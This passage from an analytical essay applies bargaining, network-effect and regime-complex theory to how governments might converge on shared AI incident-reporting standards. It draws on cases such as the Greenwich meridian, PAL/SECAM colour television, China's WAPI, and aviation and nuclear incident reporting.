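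(*x* − *y*) / (*r* [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *x* and *y* are the yearly values to the first state of its better and worse deals, the second state gets 1 minus those values, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs of having no deal, and *r* is the discount rate. A bigger gap between the two deals lengthens the wait, and higher costs of delay shorten it. As *r* approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

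These figures describe the slowest equilibrium. In others, one side may give way at once, and Fearon allows that an obvious focal point could speed things up. The limit of two deals also contributes to the delay. When the parties can propose any compromise and each knows how much delay hurts the other, standard bargaining models usually have them agree immediately. When they don't know this, delay can return, because a party can hold out to prove that waiting hurts it little. Compromise over a form also carries a risk, since a form that keeps every field from both sides' drafts may satisfy the two delegations but burden every company that has to complete it.

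Snidal had noticed that a long future might make states fight harder over terms, but thought that the stability of a common arrangement would usually outweigh this. The evidence does not settle whether it does. Fearon cites many studies of arms, trade and financial negotiations that stalled over who would back down, and fewer in which fear of cheating was the main obstacle. But governments that expect cheating seldom bargain seriously, so those cases are missing from the sample. These governments may discuss monitoring or sign something vague instead, so a summit that ends in a general promise to share incident information may be one where they expected cheating.

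By this argument, temporary agreements should be easier to reach, because a government will concede more readily on categories that will last two years than on categories that will last thirty. This advantage disappears if everyone expects the temporary categories to become permanent, because governments will then bargain as hard over the pilot as they would over a permanent standard.

### When one side can leave

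For Fearon, the more powerful state is the one that loses less without a deal. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) is about states that lose nothing without a deal. Suppose a common incident scheme is worth 2 to a large state. The state stays if running its own system is worth 1.5, even if it dislikes some of the common definitions, and leaves if its own system is worth 2.5. The common scheme is equally good in both cases, so nobody could predict from the scheme alone whether it will survive.

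Gruber was more interested in what happens to the other states. Suppose a smaller state also got 2 from the common scheme. After the large state leaves, the scheme is worth only 1 to the smaller state, because its companies sell mainly in the larger market. Joining the large state's new system is worth 1.5. The smaller state therefore joins voluntarily but is worse off than before, because the arrangement it preferred no longer exists. Gruber called this "go-it-alone power" and used it to explain why Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement and why Italy entered the European Monetary System. In such cases, growing membership can be mistaken for growing consensus.

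In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner measured power over regulation chiefly by the size of a state's internal market, and counted only the United States and the European Union as great powers at the time. When the great powers agree, Drezner expects effective common standards. If smaller states object, the great powers write the rules in a smaller club and press the others to comply, as they did with parts of international finance. When the great powers disagree, they produce rival standards if each has allies. If they have few allies, the likely result is *sham standards* that governments sign but do not enforce.

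Genetically modified crops are Drezner's main example of rival standards. The United States relied on World Trade Organization rules, which generally require countries to have scientific evidence when they restrict food imports for safety reasons. The European Union backed the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which lets governments refuse imports as a precaution when the science is uncertain. Both sides could cite a multilateral agreement, so having an international institution did not end the disagreement.

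If Drezner is right, a shared exchange among the biggest powers would mostly show that they had already agreed, and an exchange among small states could do little to stop the big ones from diverging. But market size may matter less for incident reports than for products. A government can keep foreign goods out until they meet its standard, but it has no similar way to make a foreign regulator send a report.

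Market size also doesn't explain who writes the technical detail. Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe studied this in *Setting International Standards* (2003) and *The New Global Rulers* (2011). In private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), company experts do much of the drafting, and each country has one member organisation. A German or British company that dislikes a draft can go to a single national institute with an established role in the international body. In the United States, hundreds of competing organisations write product standards. American companies therefore tended to hear about international drafts later, when changes were more difficult to make, and found it harder to present a common position.

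In accounting, the United States had the advantage instead, because it had one established national standard-setter that fitted well with the international accounting board, while Europe's arrangements were more fragmented. A country with the largest AI companies could similarly have little influence over an incident taxonomy if those companies send their comments through competing organisations. The outcome might also be settled before any diplomat discusses it.

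### Using old institutions and building new ones

States usually have existing institutions to choose from. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal argue that officials have limited time and information, so they look for an institution that is good enough. They first *use* the one that already handles similar problems. If that does not work, they *select* another existing one, and if that fails too, they try to *change* one. They *create* a new institution only as a last resort, because doing so is expensive and the outcome is uncertain.

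A health ministry that learns of a dangerous fault in an AI diagnostic tool would first report it as a problem with a medical device. If the device form has no place to name the underlying AI model, the ministry might try the cybersecurity agency's form, then ask one of the two agencies to add a field, and propose a dedicated AI exchange only if the agency refused. A transport ministry would go through the same steps from a different starting point. Each ministry could end up with a workable channel that the other cannot use, so incompatible systems can arise even if nobody wants a rival.

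Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term *regime complex* in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) to describe a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. They studied the ownership of seeds and other plant material. In 1983 members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treated this material as a common heritage, open to all. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's sovereignty over its own resources, and the World Trade Organization's rules required members to protect intellectual property in plant varieties. Governments took proposals to whichever forum was likely to favour them. Where the resulting rules conflicted, negotiators often used broad language and left the details for later.

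Robert Keohane and David Victor were more hopeful in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They thought a single comprehensive climate regime was politically out of reach, and that loosely linked institutions could adapt faster and let willing groups go ahead on particular problems. They also warned that the links could be too weak and the rules contradictory. In incident reporting, loosely linked institutions should do little harm as long as they can use each other's records.

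Some overlap between institutions is deliberate. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's 2014 article "Contested Multilateralism" uses that term for cases where dissatisfied states or other actors use one multilateral institution to challenge another. These actors may move an issue to an existing body that is more favorable to them, or build a competitor. Both strategies depend on a credible alternative, since a threat to leave has little effect without one.

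The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), founded in 2009, is an example of states building a rival institution. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the effort, partly because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected renewable energy in favour of fossil fuels and nuclear power. IRENA competed with the older agency for authority, but the two later ran a joint database of renewable energy policies. Rival institutions can therefore still keep compatible records.

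On Jupille and colleagues' account, we should expect a new institution when the existing ones cannot do the job. On Morse and Keohane's, we should also expect one when an existing institution does its job but serves somebody else's interests. How the founders treat the old body's definitions should help distinguish the two cases. If they keep the definitions and add what was missing, they were probably solving a practical problem, whereas replacing definitions that worked suggests a challenge to the old body.

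### Conditions that history can test

These authors' arguments imply that states are more likely to converge on one institution when:

- The candidate institutions give each state similar benefits, and the states have similar power (Garrett and Weingast). Long deadlocks over categories that cost nobody anything would count against this.
- Going without an agreement is expensive for everyone, or the states can genuinely reopen the terms later (Fearon).
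- The largest markets already want similar rules (Drezner). In that case their agreement should come before the shared system.
- An existing body can take on the work with modest changes (Jupille and colleagues).

Rival institutions are more likely when:

- A large state gains more from its own system than from the common one, and nobody makes up the difference (Gruber).
- Two or more large powers want different rules, and each has allies (Drezner).
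- A dissatisfied coalition has failed to reform the existing body and can afford to build another (Morse and Keohane).

Testing Krasner's view against that of the focal-point theorists requires a case in which power shifts after states have settled on an institution. Krasner is probably right if the rules soon change to suit the newly powerful, but if the newly powerful keep using rules that they would not have chosen, shared expectations are part of the reason.

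## When does one technical standard win, and can translation replace it?

Some technical standards have outlived the power of the countries and companies that first promoted them. Most of the world's railways run on a track width that comes from a coal tramway near Newcastle, and ships measure longitude from a line through Greenwich in London. Standards like these last partly because of the *network effect*, in which an option becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it.

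Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe several reasons a product can become more useful as more people use it. A telephone can reach more people, a popular computer attracts more software, and a common make of car is easier to get repaired. A widely used incident format could have similar advantages, since more authorities could read each report and more analysts would know the categories.

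In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers choose before they know what others will choose, so they have to rely on their expectations. The price a company can charge is

*A* + *v*(expected size of its network) − total sales of all companies,

where *A* is the most anyone would pay for the product without a network, and *v* is the value of the network to each member.

Suppose two identical companies sell incompatible systems that cost nothing to make. The most eager buyer would pay $10 for a system with no network, and the price buyers will pay falls by $1 for every thousand systems the two companies sell in total. A network adds $11 to that price if buyers expect it to have 7,000 members, and $14 if they expect 12,000. (These numbers are invented.) If buyers expect each company to get 7,000 customers, each sells 7,000 systems at $7. If they expect the first company to get 12,000 and the second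 none, the first sells 12,000 at $12, and the second would have to pay people $2 to take its system. Buyers' expectations are right in both cases, although the products are the same. A market *tips* when a lead in users, or just the expectation of one, attracts so many more users that rivals cannot catch up.

Now suppose the systems become compatible, and the combined network has 17,000 members and is worth $15.50 to each. Each company then sells 8,500 at $8.50. The first company's revenue falls from the $144,000 it earned when it had the whole market to about $72,000, while the second company's rises from nothing to the same amount. Together the companies gain almost nothing, but the buyers' surplus, the amount by which the product's value to them exceeds its price, doubles from $72,000 to about $144,000.

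Katz and Shapiro reach the same conclusions more generally. Companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would make people better off overall, while companies with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. Regulators don't earn revenue from their incident formats, but a regulator that already receives most of the world's reports has less to gain from compatibility than one that receives few.

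### How a lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked how such a lead develops when people choose one after another. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, illustrates Arthur's model with numbers. Half the adopters initially value technology A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each technology's value rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it.

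At first people choose what they prefer, so which technology leads depends on who happens to arrive. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better by choosing A. From then on, everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing, which is called *lock-in*. An observer who knew everybody's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could not have predicted which technology would win. After lock-in, a small subsidy for B no longer changes anyone's choice.

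The winner may also be worse than the loser would have been. In another of Arthur's examples, A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would be better after more than 30 adoptions, but nobody chooses it because each newcomer looks only at the current values. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can look ahead, and that B's owner could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later.

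This dispute has centred on the QWERTY keyboard, which is fairly weak evidence for either side. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind claims of a dramatically better keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. Puffert cites a later expert estimate of about 10%. Even a 10% advantage might not justify retraining everyone.

George Stephenson used the Newcastle tramway's track gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, and many other builders copied it. Some engineers soon wanted wider tracks for more powerful engines, and others later wanted narrower tracks for mountains. Many early lines served only local traffic, so their builders saw little need to match a distant railway. By the 1870s, six gauges were in wide use in North America.

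North American railways agreed on one gauge fairly quickly once traffic between regions grew. Elsewhere, some networks had become too large to convert cheaply by the time a common gauge was clearly valuable. Puffert reports an estimate that converting Spain's network would cost $5 billion. Incident reporting systems that governments design for domestic use could run into the same problem, because more records, software and trained staff come to depend on the local categories each year.

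Users can stay with an old standard even when all of them would prefer to switch. Each would switch if certain that the others would follow, but none is certain enough to go first. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this "excess inertia" in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985).

### Four ways to become compatible

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, compare a market fight, a committee, a decision by a dominant player, and converters.

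In a standards war, the backers of rival systems compete in the market for early users and try to convince everyone else that their system will prevail. This can settle on a standard quickly, but those who backed the losing system may have to replace it, and cautious buyers may wait. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that a war between two types of 56K modem delayed adoption. It ended with a compromise that used parts of both.

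In Farrell and Saloner's 1988 model, committees take longer than markets but reach a common standard more often. Committees let engineers compare designs, but also let companies block them. Delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, increased as the internet became commercially important. Committees usually cannot make anyone use their standards, but their endorsement still seems to help. Patents that companies disclosed to standards bodies received more citations after the bodies endorsed the technology.

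A large customer, company or government can choose the standard itself. Wal-Mart did much to standardise radio tags for goods by committing to one specification. This avoids a deadlock, but the result depends on the dominant player's judgement and interests. Farrell and Simcoe also consider a mixed approach, in which a neutral outsider steps in when a committee is stuck. In their model, this often works better than waiting for the committee to finish or choosing at random at the start, even if the outsider knows little about the technology. Among governments, a mediator whom all sides accept might play a similar role.

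A converter, or *gateway*, lets users of different standards exchange information without first agreeing on a single standard. Each side publishes its specifications, and someone builds the converter. Users can also *multi-home*, or join several systems at once, as shops do when they accept several payment cards. A company that files the same incident on three countries' forms is also multi-homing, and it bears the cost itself.

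Atari built a converter so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, but Nintendo used its intellectual property rights to block it. Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that the sole supplier of a technology may have a reason to make conversion costly, and that the availability of converters can make the overall outcome worse. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, however, models two companies that negotiate over converters. Unless network effects are very large, they agree to provide converters cheaply and both gain.

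### How many must join before the rest follow?

A small model helps explain how a useful translator could make things worse. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a share *x* of jurisdictions uses a common reporting scheme, and all the others share one rival scheme. Full compatibility with everyone is worth *b* to a jurisdiction, and compatibility with some of the others is worth the same fraction of *b*. The scheme a jurisdiction already has is worth an extra *h*, because it fits local law, and joining the common scheme costs *c*. A jurisdiction gets *bx* − *c* if it joins and *b*(1 − *x*) + *h* if it stays out. Joining therefore pays when

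*x* > 1/2 + (*c* + *h*)/(2*b*).

If *b* is 10 and both *h* and *c* are 2, the threshold is 70%. A scheme with 60% of jurisdictions has a clear majority but attracts no new members. Above 70%, each new member makes joining more attractive to those still outside, so membership keeps growing.

Outsiders are a much bigger obstacle to a common scheme when they share a rival scheme than when each has its own. If each outsider had a separate scheme that nobody else could read, staying out would be worth only *h*, and the threshold would fall to (*c* + *h*)/*b*, or 40%.

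If a gateway recovers a fraction *g* of the value that jurisdictions lose by using different schemes, *b* in the formula becomes *b*(1 − *g*), because being on the same scheme as the others matters less. The last two columns of the table give the payoffs for a jurisdiction deciding whether to join when 80% already have.

| Value the gateway recovers | Share needed before joining pays | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
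|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 90% | 7 | 8 |
| 70% | No share is enough | 7.4 | 9.6 |

Translation reduces the harm of division, but also the pressure to unify. If a gateway recovers half the value lost to division, an outsider's payoff doubles from 4 to 8, but the outsider no longer wants to join alone because its payoff would fall to 7. This prevents an overall improvement, since if all the outsiders joined together, each would still get 8 and each existing member would go from 9 to 10. Once the gateway recovers more than 60% of the lost value, no outsider would join alone, however large the share of existing members.

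People are sometimes better off with two schemes and a good translator than with one scheme. When 80% have joined one scheme and the gateway recovers more than three-quarters of the lost value, the burden of moving the last 20% exceeds the total gain to everyone. Governments should worry about a mediocre gateway that works well enough to keep them on separate schemes but still loses a lot of information.

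The threshold also depends on who can use the gateway. If the gateway recovers half the value but only members can use it to read outsiders' reports, the threshold falls from 70% to 60%. If only outsiders can use it to read members' reports, the threshold rises to about 93%. An exchange trying to grow could therefore translate non-members' records while withholding its own, but this would keep safety warnings from people who might need them.

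The model treats all jurisdictions as the same size, although a large market's decision counts for more, and has them respond to current membership rather than to what they expect. It also treats *g* as a single number, but the loss from translating an incident report depends on whether the countries share a reporting format and whether they count the same events.

### Greenwich and the prime meridian

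In October 1884, delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose a prime meridian, the line from which everyone would measure longitude. Greenwich was already far ahead, used by 65% of the world's ships and 72% of their tonnage. Paris came next, with 10% of ships and 8% of tonnage. Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer in the British delegation, read these figures to the meeting, and they appear in the record of the debates, the International Meridian Conference's *International Conference Held at Washington*. The Greenwich Meridian's *The adoption of a Prime Meridian*, an online history, traces them to a paper Fleming published in 1879.

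Scientists meeting in Rome in 1883 recommended Greenwich partly because, as the best-known meridian, "it offers the most chances of being generally accepted", which is almost a definition of a focal point. A month later, North American railways adopted standard times based on Greenwich, which gave them a reason to oppose any other meridian.

France wanted a neutral meridian that crossed neither Europe nor America. Its proposal lost by 21 votes to 3, with support only from Brazil and San Domingo, now the Dominican Republic. The conference then approved Greenwich by 22 votes to 1, according to its final act. San Domingo voted against, and France and Brazil abstained.

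Neither side argued that Greenwich was better for science. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told the delegates that no meridian was more scientific than another, but some were more convenient. The French delegate Albert Lefaivre objected to Greenwich because it had only commerce in its favour, arguing that "nothing is so transitory and fugitive as power and riches".

France had the most to lose, because it would have to change its charts and give up a national tradition, and it was offered nothing in return. The scientists at Rome had hoped that Britain would respond by joining the Metre Convention, the treaty behind the metric system. In Washington the British said they were about to join but would not promise to make metric measures compulsory. Lefaivre complained that the delegates were asking France for a sacrifice without compensation.

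Navigators also had an excellent gateway between the two meridians. Paris lies about 2 degrees 20 minutes east of Greenwich, so they could convert longitudes by adding or subtracting a constant. In the model's terms, *g* was close to 1, so a large majority for Greenwich put little pressure on France. France adopted Greenwich time in 1911, but the law called it Paris mean time "retarded nine minutes and 21 seconds". French nautical documents didn't use the Greenwich meridian until January 1914, almost thirty years after the vote.

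France seems to have accepted the Greenwich meridian more because of new joint work than because of the vote. The French were sending radio time signals from the Eiffel Tower and wanted other countries to use them, which meant using Greenwich time. Astronomers also wanted to divide up the laborious calculation of star tables, which required everyone to use the same meridian.

Even this simple gateway left room for mistakes. In 1912 the French ship *La Touraine* sent the *Titanic* an ice warning that gave times by Greenwich and longitudes by Paris. Nobody suggested that this caused the sinking, but the inquiry showed the danger of mixing the two meridians.

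Lefaivre was right about power, since Britain later lost its dominance of world shipping. The prime meridian stayed at Greenwich anyway, which is some evidence against Krasner's view that rules follow power. The evidence is fairly weak because by then no country had much to gain by moving the meridian.

### Colour television

In December 1953, the United States approved NTSC, a colour television system named after the industry group that designed it, the National Television System Committee. Owners of black-and-white sets could still watch the new broadcasts. But distortion in transmission could change the colours. Arthur mentions American colour television as a technology that engineers chose for good reasons but that was later hard to abandon.

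Europeans who started later had time to improve on it. In France, Henri de France developed SECAM, which sends two parts of the colour information on alternate lines and stores one until the other arrives. In West Germany, Walter Bruch at Telefunken developed PAL, which reverses part of the colour signal on alternate lines so that errors largely cancel out.

European broadcasters hoped to agree on one system through the radio committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In March 1965, just before the committee met in Vienna, France and the Soviet Union agreed to cooperate on SECAM. The delegates in Vienna split between the three systems, and another meeting in Oslo in 1966 also ended without agreement. Regular colour broadcasts began in 1967, with PAL in Britain and West Germany and SECAM in France and the Soviet Union.

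As Farrell and Simcoe note, the ITU and its predecessor had managed the compatibility of international telecommunications since 1865. Everybody therefore knew where to negotiate a colour television standard, but no standard was the obvious choice. NTSC had the longest record and was established in the United States and Japan, but almost no one in Europe owned a colour set. PAL and SECAM were each backed by a government and an industry. Within each country, coordination was easy because the government could choose for all its broadcasters, and viewers then had to buy sets that matched.

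The division meant that manufacturers had to make different sets for different countries and lost some of the savings of a single large market. East Germany chose SECAM, so many of its viewers saw West German colour programmes in black and white unless they had a set that could also decode PAL.

According to *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017), a split like this is inefficient when network effects are strong, users have similar tastes, and sunk costs make it hard to restore compatibility later through converters or a coordinated switch. Television only partly met these conditions. Viewers everywhere wanted much the same thing, but most watched domestic channels, and broadcasters could convert foreign programmes before showing them. Converting between PAL and SECAM was fairly easy because most countries that used them had the same number of lines per picture and pictures per second.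 NTSC differed in both, so conversion needed more complex equipment, which the BBC had ready for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico.

These gateways made the split tolerable, and it lasted more than forty years. It ended in Europe when digital broadcasting made the old equipment obsolete, and France and Germany adopted the same digital system. Replacing the technology gave other countries the same opportunity to unify, but the United States chose a different system.

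### WAPI and Wi-Fi

China tried to replace the security method in Wi-Fi, a standard whose products were already on sale around the world by 2003. The original method had serious flaws. In May 2003 China issued its own, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), and then announced that it would become compulsory for wireless equipment sold in the country.

The government kept the encryption method secret and licensed it only to selected Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them, which could mean showing product designs to a competitor. Intel said it would not support WAPI by the June 2004 deadline, and senior American officials protested to Beijing. In April 2004, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

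China then sought approval for WAPI from the International Organization for Standardization and its sister body for electrical standards. Their joint committee was also considering 802.11i, an improved security method from the American-based engineering association that had written the Wi-Fi standard. Approval needed two-thirds of the participating national members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. In March 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI.

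Wi-Fi's main advantage was the equipment that people already owned. Laptop makers wanted to sell one product that worked in every airport, and Chinese travellers wanted to buy one. China's large home market was not enough to make manufacturers elsewhere switch, especially when switching meant depending on competitors for a licence. American pressure also mattered, so the result does not show that Wi-Fi would have won on network effects alone.

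The companies behind WAPI lost the chance to earn licence fees abroad. Chinese consumers also lost out for a while, because the iPhone had no Wi-Fi when it first went on official sale in China in October 2009. By then regulators were willing to approve phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and an iPhone with both followed in 2010.

No gateway translated between the security methods of WAPI, China's national standard, and Wi-Fi, so a phone had to contain both. This was affordable because WAPI used the same radio technology as Wi-Fi and differed mainly in how a device proved its identity and encrypted data. Manufacturers paid for the extra work, China kept its standard, and Chinese phones could still connect to ordinary Wi-Fi networks abroad.

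## What did accident reporting do in aviation and nuclear power?

Accident reporting did not split along Cold War lines, whereas colour television standards in Europe partly did. The Soviet Union joined the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1970 and joined the same nuclear incident reporting system as Western countries more than a year before the Chernobyl accident. Aviation and nuclear power are therefore good cases for studying whether shared reporting brings rival powers under common rules or whether the common rules have to come first.

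### Aviation began with a treaty

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which still governs international civil aviation, requires a member country to hold an inquiry when an aircraft from another member country has an accident on its territory involving death, serious injury or a serious technical defect. The country holding the inquiry must let the country where the aircraft is registered send observers, and must give that country the findings.

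Investigators met in 1946 and 1947 to work out how accident inquiries should run. In 1951 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted their procedures as Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. According to the foreword to ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), states may depart from the annex if they tell ICAO how their own rules differ. They may not depart from the three basic duties to hold an inquiry, admit observers and hand over the findings. A government could therefore join without first rewriting all its national procedures.

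Many countries use airliners built elsewhere and cannot correct design faults themselves. In 1962, ICAO's assembly urged members to notify the country of manufacture promptly after an accident, and a 1965 amendment to ICAO's annex on accident investigation gave that country rights and duties in the inquiry. Rules on exchanging information about incidents, as well as accidents, took effect only in 1973. ICAO's Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP) began in 1976, twenty-five years after the annex was adopted.

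ADREP collects coded summaries. According to a guide from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, the country that ran an inquiry sends ICAO the date, place, aircraft model, phase of flight and category of event when the inquiry ends. The categories come from the ADREP taxonomy, so if a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain, every country should file the crash as "controlled flight into terrain".

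According to the training company Sassofia (2018), ICAO adopted ECCAIRS, a reporting system built by the European Union, for ADREP in 2004, and the EU offered it to other countries free of charge. ICAO's website says countries can now fill in an online form, run their national database on ECCAIRS, or keep their own database and connect it through a gateway.

Giving away the software also gave Europe more influence. *The role of Taxonomies*, on the EU's reporting portal aviationreporting.eu, explains that detailed management of the taxonomy has gradually passed from ICAO to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A regional regulator now manages categories used worldwide, apparently because it maintained the tool that everyone needed.

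The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970, two years after Aeroflot began flying to New York. The People's Republic of China took up its membership in 1974. Both accepted accident rules that others had written, and both were members by the time ICAO's accident reporting system, ADREP, began. But the Soviet Union continued to certify airliners under its own design rules, so shared accident reporting did not give the Soviet and Western blocs a common regime for building aircraft.

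### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

Confidential reporting spread the other way, from one country's practice to an international rule. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

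The FAA wanted a system that would pass on such warnings, but expected its enforcement role to discourage people from reporting. It therefore asked NASA to act as a third party, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Anyone involved in a flight can send NASA a report form. A NASA analyst reads it, may phone the reporter for details, and then removes anything that could identify them. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. If the hazard looks serious, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it. NASA does not verify the reports, so it leaves the recipient to investigate (NASA, *ASRS Database Online*).

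The immunity is limited. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed a report within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection. The immunity gives pilots more reason to report slips that the FAA might notice anyway, such as flying at the wrong altitude, so those slips are probably overrepresented in the data.

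NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. In 2025 it received an average of 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service.

Britain started a similar programme in 1982 and Australia in 1988, and NASA helped found an international group of confidential reporting systems in 1989. ICAO added provisions on voluntary, non-punitive reporting to Annex 13 in 2001, 25 years after ASRS opened. The national programmes exchange lessons but keep separate files, probably in part because a country's promise of immunity holds only under its own law.

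### Did the reports make flying safer?

The TWA crash is good evidence that a report could save lives, because another crew already knew about the hazard. NASA says ASRS also had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical phases of flight. But it calls the number of accidents that reporting has prevented "unknowable".

Flying has become safer. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) gives one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for about every 760,000 in 2025. But accident rates for jets had already fallen steeply in the 1960s, before ADREP or ASRS existed. Better engines, flight simulators and cockpit warnings all contributed. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Both that device and ASRS may have prevented later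 crashes of the same kind, so their effects are hard to separate.

Safety audits are another possible cause. Airlines on the audit registry of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines (IATA, 2026). However, well-run airlines may be more willing to undergo an audit, so the audits themselves may not explain the difference.

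Report counts are a poor measure of safety. When reports to one American programme for business aviation fell in 2025, the foundation that runs it cautioned that the drop might only mean fewer employees were taking part. In its mid-year review a year later, the foundation said its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much risk had changed (ACSF, 2026).

IATA's figures also allow a rough comparison between regions that complete their accident reports and those that don't.

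| Region | Accident reports completed as required, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Africa completes the smallest share of its reports and has the most accidents per flight. Among the other regions, though, the former Soviet states complete the largest share and have the most accidents per flight, while North Asia has by far the fewest accidents per flight and completes only two-thirds of its reports. The columns don't match exactly, because the first covers the countries responsible for investigating and the second covers the airlines registered in each region. Even if they did, comparing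 regions would leave out much of the benefit of reporting, since a report written in Canada can prevent an accident wherever the same model of aircraft flies.

### When the report never comes

Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and a final one within a year if possible. Countries worldwide completed reports for only 63% of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023, according to IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). Missing reports also make accidents harder to classify. IATA files some accidents under "other end state", in some cases because it has too little information to classify them, and African accidents account for most of these since 2018.

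ICAO cannot fine a government for failing to report, and it does not normally take part in investigations unless the responsible state asks. Searle, IATA's safety director, describes several responses. Amendments to Annex 13 make it clearer that a country can delegate an investigation to another state or a regional body, and can invite independent observers. IATA, ICAO and the pilots' federation have published a step-by-step guide, and IATA has collected safety recommendations from final reports in one database.

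These measures should mainly help countries that lack trained investigators. The amendments also stress transparency and access to evidence, but a government that withholds an embarrassing finding still faces little more than criticism. Enforcement is this weak even though the treaty obligation is eighty years old and aviation accidents are rare and almost impossible to hide.

### Nuclear power began with the reports

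In nuclear power, governments exchanged incident reports before they had a safety treaty. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) approved an international system for this in 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 added impetus to the existing plan (NEA, *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback*, 2015). OECD countries formally approved the system's operation in 1981, and in 1983 the IAEA extended it to all its members with nuclear power programmes. The two agencies still run it jointly, now as the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS).

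Later, in 1989, the IAEA recommended a scheme for national reporting of unusual events, which it based on what countries were already doing, according to its *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, then obliged its members to collect operating experience, act on it and share it through existing channels. The IAEA had been publishing voluntary safety codes since the 1970s, but the binding rules came after shared reporting, whereas in aviation they came before it.

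This order does not prove that the reports produced the treaty. Chernobyl happened in between and gave governments a much stronger reason to negotiate.

Each member country appoints a coordinator, who decides which events would interest other countries. For urgent matters, the coordinator can send a short report within a month, followed by a fuller one on the causes, corrective action and lessons. The system had 35 member countries and more than 4,300 reports when NEA and IAEA published *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020). Members add about 80 reports a year, roughly the number ASRS receives in five hours. The two counts are not quite comparable, because pilots send NASA raw accounts of their own mistakes, while the nuclear reports are analyses that a government has selected for foreign experts.

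Annual submissions fell from 231 reports in 1985 to 77 in 2018. Governments may have had fewer incidents to report, become more selective, or lost interest. The NEA and IAEA warn that the number of reports cannot measure how safe the plants are.

### The Soviet Union joined before Chernobyl

The NEA's original system had only Western members. After the IAEA widened it, East Germany joined in January 1984, the Soviet Union in September 1984 and Czechoslovakia in January 1985, according to the membership list in the IAEA Bulletin (1986). The United States followed in August 1985, entering the wider system through the NEA. This sequence resembles Weber's experiments, in which small groups that had learned to coordinate could sometimes keep coordinating as they grew. Today the members include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Iran.

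Soviet officials could join and still not act on what others had learned. Romanov, the deputy director of a nuclear information institute in Moscow, later wrote that Soviet experts had not taken Three Mile Island particularly seriously. They also failed to act on the results of 1983 tests at their own Ignalina plant, which showed that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power. This flaw remained in April 1986, when it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

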